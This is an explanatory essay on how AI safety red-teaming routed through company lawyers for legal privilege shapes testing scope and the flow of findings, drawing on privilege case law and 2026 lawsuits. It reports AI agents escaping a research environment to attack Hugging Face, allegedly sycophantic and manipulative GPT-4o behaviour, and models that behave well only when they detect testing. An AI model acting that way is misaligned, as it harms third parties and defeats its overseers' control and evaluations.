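# How routing AI safety evaluations through lawyers changes what gets tested and who learns

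## Safety tests, lawsuits and legal privilege

Lawyer-directed testing of an AI system is safety testing that a company's lawyers commission and supervise, with legal advice as its stated purpose. Companies choose this arrangement partly because American law lets a client keep its dealings with its lawyers confidential. A company may be able to withhold a tester's report from someone who is suing it if the tester reports to a lawyer, but usually not if the tester reports to an engineering manager. Companies already handle many investigations of computer break-ins this way. With AI, the practice raises the questions of whether lawyers look for the same harms that engineers would and whether the findings reach people who could act on them.

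### What a test leaves behind

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or tends to do, that could cause harm. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail or misbehave. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, a guide for company lawyers by Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, describes the usual method. Testers write sequences of inputs on chosen topics and try to get the system to break its rules or bypass its filters by flooding it with content, inserting malicious code or wording requests inventively. They work from a threat model, which lists the harms to look for and how each could come about, and they seldom find a harm that is not on the list.

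Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot will talk about sex with a user who claims to be thirteen. Testers write several hundred prompts in the voice of such a user and save the replies. A human or automated grader marks each exchange as a pass or a failure, and the failure rate is the share of exchanges that fail. Someone then rates how serious the failures are and recommends fixes, such as a filter, further training or a later launch. People inside the company use all of this material in their ordinary work, and it can also be used in court.

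| What the exercise produces | Who normally uses it | What someone suing could argue from it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Testers, who run them again on the next version | The company had thought of this misuse |
| Transcripts | Engineers, who need to see how the system failed | The system did the same thing before release |
| Failure rate | Managers, who decide whether to release | The company knew how often it happened |
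| Severity ratings | Safety leads, who decide what to fix first | The company knew how bad it was |
| Recommended fixes | Engineers, and whoever pays for their time | A remedy existed and the company had heard of it |

A failure rate means little unless the reader knows which prompts were used. Testers pick prompts that they expect to cause trouble, so a rate of 60 per cent does not mean that the system misbehaves in 60 per cent of ordinary conversations. Engineers take this for granted, but company lawyers know that a jury may not understand it.

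### Discovery, and what a known flaw costs

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. In American federal courts, a party may demand any unprivileged material that bears on a claim or defence, if the demand is proportionate to the case. State courts have broadly similar rules. Lawyers can request documents, including emails, chat messages and test logs. They can also send interrogatories, which are written questions that the other side must answer under oath, and take depositions, in which they question witnesses under oath before trial.

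Proper red teaming creates a lot of material that could be used in lawsuits. Eichen and colleagues list messages between testers, notes of each step, the fixes tried and the final conclusions, and they acknowledge that companies therefore have a reason not to write such things down. In their account, a company is in the worst position if it ran the test and cannot show that it acted on the result.

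The law of negligence explains why. A person who sues for negligence must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it took less than reasonable care, and that she was harmed as a result. Much depends on whether the company could have foreseen the harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L, or B < P × L. Courts use the formula as a guide and rarely put numbers into it. But a red-team report could help a plaintiff do so, since the failure rate bears on P, the severity rating on L and the recommended fix on B.

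A company that never tested its system can still lose a lawsuit, because a jury may decide that a reasonable company would have tested it. But a single email may be enough to prove that a company knew of a danger, and it takes experts and a good deal of argument to prove that it should have known.

This difference matters more with AI. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that the autonomy of modern AI systems obscures the foreseeability and intent on which liability rules depend, so the people who built or used a system can avoid responsibility by pointing to its independence. It proposes a new framework of evidence in which courts would, for instance, examine a system's safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care. If a defendant claimed that nobody could have predicted a failure, a dated transcript of the same failure from before the launch would be a much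 simpler rebuttal.

A company that knew of a danger may also have to pay punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish the defendant. California law requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard for the safety of others. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must be at fault, so a warning that stopped with a junior tester counts for less than one that an executive read. The best-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), about a passenger burned in a Ford Pinto. Ford's own crash tests had punctured fuel tanks at about 21 miles an hour, and fixes were available for a few dollars a car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, the trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and a California appeal court upheld the smaller sum.

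### Knowledge as evidence in the cases of 2026

A court has already heard testimony about red-team results. New Mexico sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and the central question at the trial in Santa Fe early in 2026 was what the company knew about its platforms' effects on children. Newsday (2026) reported that the state accused Meta of failing to disclose the risks, and that Meta's lawyers said the company has built-in protections for teenagers but conceded that some dangerous content gets through. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, testified about internal red-team documents on a Meta chatbot. According to a report of 6 June 2025, the chatbot failed 66.8 per cent of the tests on child sexual exploitation, 63.6 per cent of those on sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8 per cent of those on suicide and self-harm.

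Meta replied that these results were why it never launched the product. If so, the test served its purpose, and a witness for the other side still read out the numbers. According to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*, the jury found that Meta had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused. The verdict was $375 million, and a judge later added $567 million. The unreleased chatbot may have had little to do with the verdict, but a company lawyer deciding how to set up the next red-team exercise would still remember the headline figure.

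On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over harm that happened during testing. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) escaped OpenAI's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some 700 agents took part over about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

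The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, rather than for negligence, and it wants court orders and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. As in a negligence claim, though, it argues from what the company knew to what it should have done. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27 of them. The state also accuses the company of obstruction. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The redactions don't prove that OpenAI was relying on legal privilege, because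 companies also redact for other reasons, such as trade secrets and security. OpenAI's spokesman, quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), said that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the state was singling it out for something every major laboratory has run into. No court has yet tested either side's account.

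Four days earlier, on 12 November, four nonprofit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same competition law. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the July attack and other incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. It also cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who predicted in 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, as well as Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

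Statements of this kind show that a company took a category of danger seriously, but not that it knew a particular product would fail in a particular way. A plaintiff with a specific injury needs evidence of that knowledge, which a test result provides. Lawyers in seven other suits, filed in California, already allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and did plead negligence, along with strict liability and fraud (PPC Land, 2026). The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said the company had suppressed internal safety warnings, according to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). If these cases reach discovery, the plaintiffs will ask for the warnings themselves.

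### Privilege, work product and waiver

Two protections may let a company refuse to hand over documents in a lawsuit. The first, attorney-client privilege, covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It is close to absolute, so where it applies, a judge does not weigh how badly the other side needs the document.

Work-product protection covers material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947) to stop one side's lawyer from relying on the other's preparation. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege because an opponent can obtain factual material by showing a substantial need and no other practical way to get the equivalent. Courts protect a lawyer's own opinions and strategy much more closely. A routine test before a product launch is unlikely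 to qualify if no lawsuit is expected.

A company can waive either protection, usually by sharing the protected material. Showing a privileged report to outsiders can waive the privilege. Eichen and colleagues warn that this includes voluntarily disclosing it to a regulator, and that even a partial disclosure or a summary may expose the underlying findings. Circulating a report too freely inside the company can also waive the privilege, so they advise keeping it within the smallest possible need-to-know group, meaning the employees who may see it without endangering the privilege. When they wrote, no court had ruled directly on privilege for AI red teaming. They thought it would probably hold if lawyers directed the work in order to give legal advice, but said there were no guarantees.

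### *Upjohn* and the difference between a fact and a communication

The leading American authority on privilege inside companies is *Upjohn Co. v. United States*, a 1981 Supreme Court case. In January 1976, accountants found during an audit that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, had paid foreign officials to secure government business. They told the company's general counsel, Gerard Thomas, who consulted outside lawyers and the chairman and opened an internal investigation. The chairman sent a letter and a questionnaire to all foreign general and area managers. He explained that Thomas, as general counsel, was investigating any such payments, told the managers to treat the matter as highly confidential and asked them to send their answers directly to Thomas. The lawyers also interviewed these managers and about 33 other officers and employees.

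Upjohn then voluntarily reported some questionable payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission and sent a copy of the report to the Internal Revenue Service, which opened an inquiry and demanded the questionnaires and interview notes. Upjohn refused to hand them over.

The federal appeal court sided mostly with the government. It applied the control-group test, under which the privilege covers only employees senior enough to direct the company's response to legal advice. Most of the managers were not that senior. The judges feared that a wider privilege would encourage senior management to avoid unpleasant facts and would create too broad a "zone of silence". The same concern applies almost unchanged to AI tests directed by lawyers.

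The Supreme Court rejected the control-group test without a dissent. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that a lawyer needs the facts before giving advice, and that in a large company the facts often lie with middle-level and junior employees, whose actions can get the company into legal trouble. The test also made it harder for lawyers to pass their advice on to the employees who had to follow it, and could discourage companies from asking lawyers how to obey complicated laws. Rehnquist also wrote that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all", and lower courts could not agree on who belonged to a control group.

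The Court did not set a general rule to replace the test. It held that Upjohn's questionnaires were privileged because of the facts of the case. Employees had answered the company's lawyers on their superiors' instructions, about matters within their own duties, knowing that the purpose was to get legal advice, and the company had kept the answers confidential. For interview notes that went beyond employees' answers, the Court applied work-product protection and required a much stronger showing of need than the government had made.

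Rehnquist also wrote that the privilege protects what an employee told the lawyer, but not the underlying facts. The tax authority could still ask any manager whether he had paid an official, when and how much. Upjohn had given the tax authority the names of those who had answered, and the authority's agents had already interviewed about 25 of them. The Court accepted that reading the lawyers' file would have been more convenient, but said convenience was not a good enough reason to allow it.

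### What the limit means for a failure rate

Upjohn's managers knew about the payments before any lawyer asked. A failure rate is harder to separate into fact and communication. A chatbot's tendency to misbehave exists whether or not anyone measures it, but a finding of, say, 412 failures in 1,000 attempts exists only because someone ran the test. If lawyers ordered the test, the document that first records the finding is also the communication.

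In the example of the chatbot and the thirteen-year-old, if a parent sues and the privilege holds, the parent's lawyer cannot get the report or ask an engineer what she told the company's counsel. He can still ask the engineer under oath whether the chatbot talks about sex with users who say they are thirteen, and how often, and he can put the same question to the company in an interrogatory. The company may not refuse to answer merely because it has told its lawyers the answer. Eichen and colleagues go further, saying that employees must answer even when they learned the facts only from the privileged report. A company would probably resist that, arguing that giving the exact number amounts to reading the report aloud.

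The parent has other ways to get evidence. An engineering log that existed before the lawyers got involved does not become privileged because someone forwards it to them. An expert could also run a new test if the parent's lawyer can get the model as it stood at the time. That may take a court order, since companies retire old versions and never release others.

A litigant can therefore still get the facts by knowing what to ask and finding a witness who knows the answer, but a smaller need-to-know group means fewer such witnesses. Outside a lawsuit, the *Upjohn* limit gives nobody a right to the failure rate, whether they are an engineer on another team, a parent choosing an app, or a regulator with no power to compel an answer.

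This leads to two claims about lawyer-directed testing that need separate evidence. The first is that lawyers narrow the threat model. Because they have to tie the test to legal advice, they may steer it towards harms for which existing law allows a claim, a fine or a prosecution, and away from dangers that no law yet covers. The second is that lawyer direction delays or blocks learning, because every additional reader puts the privilege at some risk. On the other hand, companies without this protection might test less or write less down.

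Hardly anyone has measured these effects inside an AI developer. The companies have published almost nothing on how many red-team exercises their lawyers direct, what those exercises leave out or how long the findings take to reach engineers. Most of the evidence comes from court rulings, investigations of computer break-ins and companies in other industries, and it applies only partly to AI.

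## When a court will keep a safety test confidential

When a company wants to withhold a test report from someone suing it, the judge asks why the company commissioned the test. Attorney-client privilege requires that the company wanted legal advice, and work-product protection requires that it expected a lawsuit. Safety tests nearly always have other purposes too, such as fixing the product or deciding when to release it, so most disputes are about mixed motives.

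The company has to prove that the documents are privileged. It lists those it is withholding in a privilege log, its opponent challenges the doubtful entries, and the judge may read some of the documents in private. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published ruling on whether an AI developer's own red-team results are privileged. The nearest rulings are about computer break-ins, and they are an unreliable guide. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Application of Attorney-Client Privilege and Work-Product Protection* (2020), from a legal research institute, describes an absence of "settled law" on cybersecurity documents. It notes that judges had often ruled on product safety investigations but seldom on penetration tests, which are similar to AI red teaming except that specialists try to break into a company's own network instead of testing an AI system.

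### Legal advice among other motives

Most federal courts protect a communication made for both legal and non-legal reasons only if its primary purpose was legal advice. A leading recent example is *In re Grand Jury* (2022, first issued in 2021), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. A grand jury investigating a company's owner had demanded documents from the company and its law firm. The trial judge found that some of the documents were mainly for tax advice rather than legal advice, and held the company and the law firm in contempt for refusing to hand them over.

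On appeal, they asked for a looser test, borrowed from work-product law, that would protect any communication made because of a need for legal advice. The judges refused, reasoning that privilege exists so that clients can speak candidly to lawyers about any legal matter, not only a coming lawsuit. They also warned that the looser test would tempt companies "to add layers of lawyers to every business decision".

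The federal appeal court in Washington, D.C. has been more willing to grant confidentiality. *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014) arose from an allegation by Harry Barko, who worked for the defence contractor KBR, that the company had defrauded the government by inflating costs and taking kickbacks in wartime Iraq. He asked for the records of an earlier internal investigation, which KBR's legal department had overseen. The trial judge ordered KBR to produce them, reasoning that defence regulations and company policy had prompted the investigation, rather than a need for legal advice.

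Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the appeals court, wrote the opinion overturning that order. He said the trial judge's test would protect a communication only if legal advice were its sole purpose. He also thought that when a company has two overlapping purposes, it is often impossible to identify one as primary. He found it enough that legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation, even though regulations required the investigation and non-lawyers had conducted many of the interviews at the lawyers' direction.

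The Ninth Circuit saw merit in this reasoning but left open whether to adopt it. It thought the choice would matter only in close cases, where the legal purpose is as significant as the non-legal one. In October 2022 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, and it heard argument the following January, according to a later update to Federal Tax Crimes' blog post *Ninth Circuit Adopts Primary Purpose Test for Attorney-Client Privilege* (2021). Two weeks later it dismissed the case without deciding it.

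Suppose a developer's lawyer commissions a test of how a chatbot talks to children, partly to advise on a child-protection law and partly to help managers choose a launch date. If the two purposes are equally important, a judge in Washington, D.C. would probably keep the report confidential, while a federal judge in California might or might not.

State law complicates this further, because federal courts apply state privilege rules to state-law claims. In Washington State, showing a document to a lawyer does not make it privileged if the company prepared it for some purpose besides legal advice and meant other people to read it. According to *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), California is more liberal because its courts look at the dominant purpose of the whole lawyer-client relationship. OpenAI could rely on that rule in the seven suits over GPT-4o,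 which are in California's state courts.

### Work product and the world without a lawsuit

Under the usual test, a document counts as work product if the company created it because it expected litigation and would not otherwise have created it "in substantially similar form". The judge has to consider what the company would have done if a lawsuit were unlikely, but need not rank its motives. Some courts instead ask whether litigation was the "driving force" behind the document. Many courts also require that the company had reasonable grounds for expecting a lawsuit.

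Routine work tends to fail this test. A company whose customer data was stolen needs to know how the thieves got in, so it would commission much the same report whether or not anyone sued. To keep the report confidential, the company has to show that the version prepared for its lawyers differs from the one the business needed anyway.

### Technical experts who work for lawyers

Lawyers rarely test software themselves, so attorney-client privilege has to cover the people they hire. The rule that extends it to them comes from a tax investigation. Louis Kovel, a former tax agent with accounting skills who worked for a law firm, refused to tell a grand jury what one of the firm's clients had told him. The trial judge believed that only a lawyer could claim the privilege and sentenced Kovel to a year in prison for contempt.

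In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), Judge Henry Friendly ruled that attorney-client privilege can cover an accountant who helps a lawyer understand what a client is saying. He compared the accountant to an interpreter, whose presence should not destroy the privilege when the client speaks only a foreign language. Accounting, he observed, is a foreign language to some lawyers almost all the time. He rejected both the government's view that the privilege could never cover an accountant and Kovel's view that it always covered anyone on a law firm's payroll. There is no privilege if the client wants only an accounting service, or wants the accountant's advice and not the lawyer's. The court sent the case back because nobody had established what the client had wanted.

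A red team is only partly like an interpreter, because it discovers things that nobody knew instead of conveying what the client already knows. In 1999, the same appeal court refused to extend Kovel's rule to an investment banker whose information about a proposed deal had helped a company's tax lawyer. The lawyer's need for the information was not enough to make it privileged. Other judges have read the rule more broadly and protected the findings of computer investigators. A developer's claim of privilege should therefore be strongest when a lawyer needs the testers to explain how a system behaves before she can answer a legal question. The claim is weak if the engineers mainly want the testers' opinion on what to fix.

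An AI system might one day count as such an expert. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, were not privileged, partly because the defendant had consulted it on his own initiative. Rakoff remarked that Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent if the lawyer had told the defendant to use it. The ruling did not depend on this remark, but developers use AI to write red-team prompts and grade the replies, so their lawyers will probably cite it.

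### Target's two investigations

The most useful ruling for companies concerns the retailer Target, which announced in December 2013 that hackers had stolen its customers' data. Customers and banks sued, and the banks challenged 370 entries on Target's privilege log. They argued that Target would have had to investigate and repair the breach anyway, to keep its customers and protect itself against further attacks.

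Target replied that it had run two investigations. In the ordinary one, a team from the telecoms company Verizon worked on behalf of several credit card brands, and Target did not claim privilege for that team's report. In the other, a separate Verizon team worked for Target's outside lawyers, alongside a task force that Target set up at its lawyers' request. The two teams did not discuss the substance of the lawyers' investigation with each other.

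In *In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2015), Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Keyes read a sample of the disputed documents and mostly sided with Target. He accepted that the task force had concentrated on informing the lawyers rather than repairing the breach. The banks also could not show a substantial need for the protected work product, because they already had the other team's report and forensic images (exact copies of computer data). But he ordered Target to hand over email updates from its chief executive to the board, because they contained no legal advice or request for it and nothing suggested that they were written because of a lawsuit.

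Two-track testing means running one test programme for legal advice and a separate one for ordinary business and engineering use. Its main legal support is *Target*. A company that copies this method can't keep everything confidential, because a plaintiff can still demand the findings from the ordinary programme. The court in *Target* might have ruled differently if there had been no ordinary findings.

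### Companies that put a lawyer in charge too late

Most of the better-known rulings went against the company seeking confidentiality. The health insurer Premera Blue Cross hired Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, in October 2014 to review its claims data system, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. In January 2015 Mandiant found malware, part of a breach that exposed the records of about 11 million people. The next month Premera amended the contract to put outside lawyers in charge of the work already under way. In *Colcord v. Premera Blue Cross* (2017), Judge Michael Simon refused to treat the investigation as legal work merely because the supervisor had changed.

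The judge took the same view of press releases and letters to customers, even though Premera's outside lawyers had hired the public relations firm, because any company in Premera's position would have had to write them. He did protect lawyers' edits that contained legal advice, so Premera could keep those edits confidential without withholding the whole draft.

Capital One lost the data of 100 million customers in 2019 and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the day after discovering the breach. The bank and Debevoise then signed an agreement under which Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, would investigate at Debevoise's direction. Mandiant sent its report to Debevoise first. In May 2020, a magistrate judge in Virginia nevertheless ordered the bank to hand over the report, and a district judge upheld the order in June.

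Mandiant had worked for Capital One since 2015, and the new agreement covered almost the same services as the old one. The bank had paid the earlier retainer out of a "business critical" budget, and it gave the report to its board, dozens of employees, four regulators and its accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned essentially the same report without a lawsuit. In a footnote, the district judge suggested that companies could protect such work by using different suppliers, instructions or teams. Many lawyers responded by restricting reports further or telling investigators not to write them.

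The law firm Clark Hill tried to rely on *Target* when its client, the Chinese businessman Guo Wengui, sued it over a cyberattack. The firm said that one company had investigated the attack for business reasons and another for its lawyers. In 2021, Judge James Boasberg found little evidence of this and ordered Clark Hill to produce the second company's report. The firm had shared the report, which included recommendations for better security, with its IT staff and the FBI. Boasberg wrote that Clark Hill had "papered the arrangement using its attorneys" but had really wanted the investigators' cybersecurity expertise.

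Later that year, Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores in Pennsylvania, failed to keep its investigators' report confidential because the contract described their job as finding out whether a breach had occurred. The judge reasoned that a company that did not yet know whether there had been a breach could not have been expecting a lawsuit over one. The investigators had also worked alongside the company's IT staff and sent the report directly to the company. A developer that asks a red team whether its model has a problem would face the same objection that it was not yet expecting a lawsuit.

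Companies sometimes win. The credit bureau Experian kept a Mandiant report confidential in 2017, although Mandiant had worked for it before. Experian had given its own incident team only a redacted version. Marriott kept an IBM report confidential in 2021, even though it contained security recommendations, because Marriott's lawyers had hired IBM to help with a specific legal problem. In *Leonard v. McMenamins* (2023), however, a federal judge in Washington State rejected a comparison with *Target*, which McGuireWoods counts among the few cases in which companies successfully claimed work-product protection.

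Most of these rulings are trial judges' orders, which other judges need not follow, and they depend heavily on each company's contracts and emails. But in most of them, the judge did not treat a lawyer's signature on the contract as decisive, and it would be surprising if judges treated chatbot tests differently.

### How far a report can travel inside the company

Wide circulation inside a company can waive the privilege. It can also suggest that the document's main purpose was never legal, which is how the court used it against Capital One. If dozens of technical employees receive a report, they probably want it for technical work.

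A company can show employees some of what it learned without losing its whole claim to confidentiality, as Experian did. But a redacted report may leave out what the engineers need. Knowing only that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice is of limited use to an engineer who has to find which prompts cause it. If she gets the full transcripts and uses them to repair the system, the company's opponent has a better argument that repair was the purpose of the test.

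### FirstEnergy and later business use

Companies can answer that argument with a 2025 appellate ruling, described in *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations* (Heller, Ongun and colleagues, 2025). FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, started two internal investigations after federal prosecutors charged a politician in a bribery case connected with the company. Investors sued, and the trial judge ordered FirstEnergy to hand over the investigation documents. He thought the company had investigated for business reasons, because it had used the findings in decisions such as whether to dismiss executives.

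On 3 October 2025, the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, vacated the order. Privilege and work-product protection could both survive even though the findings had informed later business decisions, according to DLA Piper's *Sixth Circuit upholds attorney-client privilege and work product protection* (2025). The judges wrote, "There is no such thing as legal advice without facts," as quoted in Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations*. FirstEnergy had gone to lawyers to learn what had happened, whether it was lawful and what liability might follow.

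An AI developer could cite *FirstEnergy* to argue that its engineers may act on a privileged test without losing the privilege. That would remove one of the main reasons for keeping findings from engineers. But FirstEnergy was facing a criminal investigation and lawsuits when it hired its lawyers, so the legal purpose of their work was hard to dispute. A developer preparing an ordinary launch faces no such crisis. The ruling also does not bind the federal courts in California, and its reasoning about later use will not help the developer if a judge decides the test had a business purpose from the start.

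### Tests before anything has gone wrong

Courts rarely protect testing done before an incident, and they disagree less about this than about investigations afterwards. After the 2017 ruling, Premera also tried to withhold technology audits conducted in 2013 and 2014, before anyone had discovered the breach. In 2019, the court described them as "normal business functions performed on a regular basis" and held that putting lawyers in charge had not changed that. A draft audit sent to a lawyer for legal advice would have been privileged, as would a new document in which a lawyer used the findings to prepare for a lawsuit.

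Work-product protection is even harder to get at this stage. Schwarcz and colleagues argue that a company cannot reasonably expect a lawsuit over its cybersecurity before that security has failed. They also think vulnerability scans, penetration tests and rehearsals for an attack are usually part of running an IT department, whoever arranges them.

The restaurant chain Arby's won an exception in 2019, when a federal judge in Georgia held that its lawyer's communications with a technical consultant before a breach were privileged. The lawyer had hired the consultant solely to help analyse whether Arby's complied with the payment card industry's security standard. That work supported a specific legal analysis, whereas Premera would have wanted its audits even if it had no lawyers.

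A legal duty to test does not turn a test into legal advice, just as a mechanic who inspects a lorry's legally required brakes is not helping a lawyer. Schwarcz and colleagues apply this reasoning to cybersecurity work that a statute or contract requires, and say that having a lawyer coordinate the work does not make it privileged. The Sedona Conference has suggested that a legally required security assessment may be privileged, though Schwarcz and colleagues complain that it gives little explanation.

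*Kellogg* supports the Sedona Conference less than it may seem to. Defence regulations required KBR's investigation, but Kavanaugh held only that a regulation does not destroy a privilege that would otherwise exist. KBR's legal department was investigating alleged fraud, and obtaining legal advice was a significant purpose of the investigation. A company that runs a mandatory test and files the result with a regulator may never have asked its lawyers for advice.

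### A model in the month before its release

Suppose a developer tests a new model a month before launch, and outside lawyers sign the contract with the red team. The developer might do better than Premera on the first part of the work-product test. OpenAI, for example, already faces lawsuits over GPT-4o's alleged manipulation of users, so it can reasonably expect more if its next model behaves the same way. The argument is weaker for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

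The second part is a bigger problem, because the developer would probably have run the test anyway. Leading developers routinely test new models and publish some of the results in reports called system cards. A plaintiff's lawyer could show the judge the card for the previous model and ask what was different this time. If the only difference is that a law firm's name now appears on the contract, the developer's claim to confidentiality is likely to fail. In a 2019 case about a breach at Dominion Dental, a judge dismissed the added words "under the direction of Counsel" as an apparent attempt to shield material from disclosure.

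The same facts weaken a claim of attorney-client privilege, since managers and engineers would want the results even if the company had no lawyers. Some places also require such testing by law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. For the reasons above, an American court would not keep a test done to satisfy such a rule confidential just because a lawyer arranged it.

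A narrower test would have a better chance of staying confidential. Suppose a lawyer needs to know whether the chatbot's replies to teenagers break a particular state law. She hires testers who do not work on the company's routine evaluations and gives them questions drawn from the statute. She receives the results herself and uses them in a memo on whether the company may launch. This is close to what Arby's did. A test that reproduces a failure after an injured user has sued would be even easier to defend, because the lawsuit is the reason for the test.

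A claim of confidentiality is harder to support when the test concerns a danger that no specific law addresses, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. The lawyer could say that she was advising on negligence, which covers many kinds of foreseeable injury. That is a real legal question, but a test broad enough to answer it would closely resemble the one the engineers wanted. The legal rules therefore favour tests that address a narrow legal question, even before any lawyer expresses a preference about what to test.

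A developer could follow *Target* by running both an ordinary testing programme and a separate one for its lawyers. This costs more, and the ordinary results remain open to discovery. If the developer shrinks the ordinary programme to leave less for plaintiffs to find, it also weakens its claim that the two were separate, because its engineers would then seem to be relying on the lawyers' tests.

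### Prompts written for a lawsuit

Courts have considered one form of AI testing directly, though the testers were suing the developer. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), authors alleged that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books without permission. Their lawyers had asked ChatGPT to summarise the books and attached some of the answers to the complaint. OpenAI wanted the rest of the prompts and answers, including those that did not help the authors' case.

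A magistrate judge ordered the authors to produce their ChatGPT prompts. He treated the prompts as factual material and thought the authors had waived protection by relying on some of the results. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín disagreed in August 2024. She gave the prompts the stronger protection that covers a lawyer's own opinions, because they were written by the authors' lawyers and reflected their thinking about how to question ChatGPT. The authors had to hand over only the material used to produce the examples in their complaint.

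The *Tremblay* ruling should help a developer whose lawyers design a test for a lawsuit that has already begun or is clearly coming. They could try hundreds of prompts and keep the failures confidential, as the plaintiffs' lawyers did with their unhelpful results. The ruling does much less for a routine evaluation, because the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote their prompts for a case they were about to file, while a red team usually writes prompts to find faults before release. A developer that wanted to rely on *Tremblay* would do best to have lawyers write the prompts, although lawyers are seldom the people best at making a chatbot fail.

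### What the factors reward

Schwarcz and colleagues identify eight factors in court rulings on data breach investigations. Judges weigh them together, though publicity probably counts for little. The table applies these factors to AI testing, and its last row adds the separate investigation that helped Target.

| What the judge looks at | What helps the company's claim | What this rewards in AI testing |
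|---|---|---|
| Who hired the testers, and when | Outside lawyers hired them after an incident | Waiting for trouble, and choosing testers who are new to the system |
| Who supervised them | Lawyers directed the work in practice | Letting lawyers settle technical questions |
| What the testers did | They helped answer a legal question | Testing for breaches of existing law instead of looking widely for faults |
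| Who paid | The law firm or the legal department | Making the amount of testing depend on the legal budget |
| Whom they worked with | Mostly the outside lawyers | Keeping testers away from the engineers who built the system |
| What the report contains | Material for legal advice, with few technical findings or fixes | Leaving out the recommendations |
| Who received it | Lawyers first, then very few others | Telling fewer engineers and managers |
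| What the company said in public | Nothing about the investigation | Not telling customers that testing is under way |
| Whether an ordinary investigation also exists | A separate team produced its own findings | Paying for two tests and keeping the teams apart |

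## How lawyer-directed red teaming chooses what to test

Law firms already sell red teaming designed to stay confidential, and some have publicly explained how they do it. Their guides, slides and brochures show what lawyers advise and what a company can buy, but they are poor evidence of how well the tests work because the firms are advertising a service. The firms also don't name any of the companies that bought it.

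Luminos.Law and DLA Piper both start from the law and work out their tests from there. Eichen and colleagues wrote their guide at Luminos.Law, a firm of lawyers and data scientists that tested AI systems for clients. DLA Piper is a large international law firm whose slides, *Addressing legal risks in GenAI* (2024), describe a service called legal red teaming, which checks whether an AI system complies with specified laws and regulations.

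### Setting up the exercise

Suppose a retailer wants a privileged test of its new shopping chatbot. Eichen and colleagues advise hiring an outside law firm, because courts are more willing to protect outside lawyers' communications than those of a company's own legal department. They consider it safest for the law firm to do the testing itself. Otherwise, the firm hires technical testers and supervises them, so that they answer to the lawyers and not to the retailer's engineers.

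The engagement letter, the contract for the work, should say that the testers are helping the lawyers advise on legal liability connected with the model. The lawyers should keep a record of how they relied on the findings and avoid any vendor that already tests for the engineers. The advice is to copy Target's two-track approach and have the lawyers' team handle only compliance and legal risk.

The lawyers' report should then link each finding to a legal implication. If an engineer wrote that the chatbot misstates the price in 3 per cent of conversations, the lawyers would add that a misstated price may break a state law on deceptive selling.

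These precautions protect the report, but they also discourage testers from studying behaviour that creates no legal liability. A tester whose contract mentions only liability has no obvious reason to spend a week on such behaviour, and if she finds it by chance, the report has no natural place for it. She may also hesitate, as some investigators of computer break-ins do, to propose tests that the lawyers have not requested.

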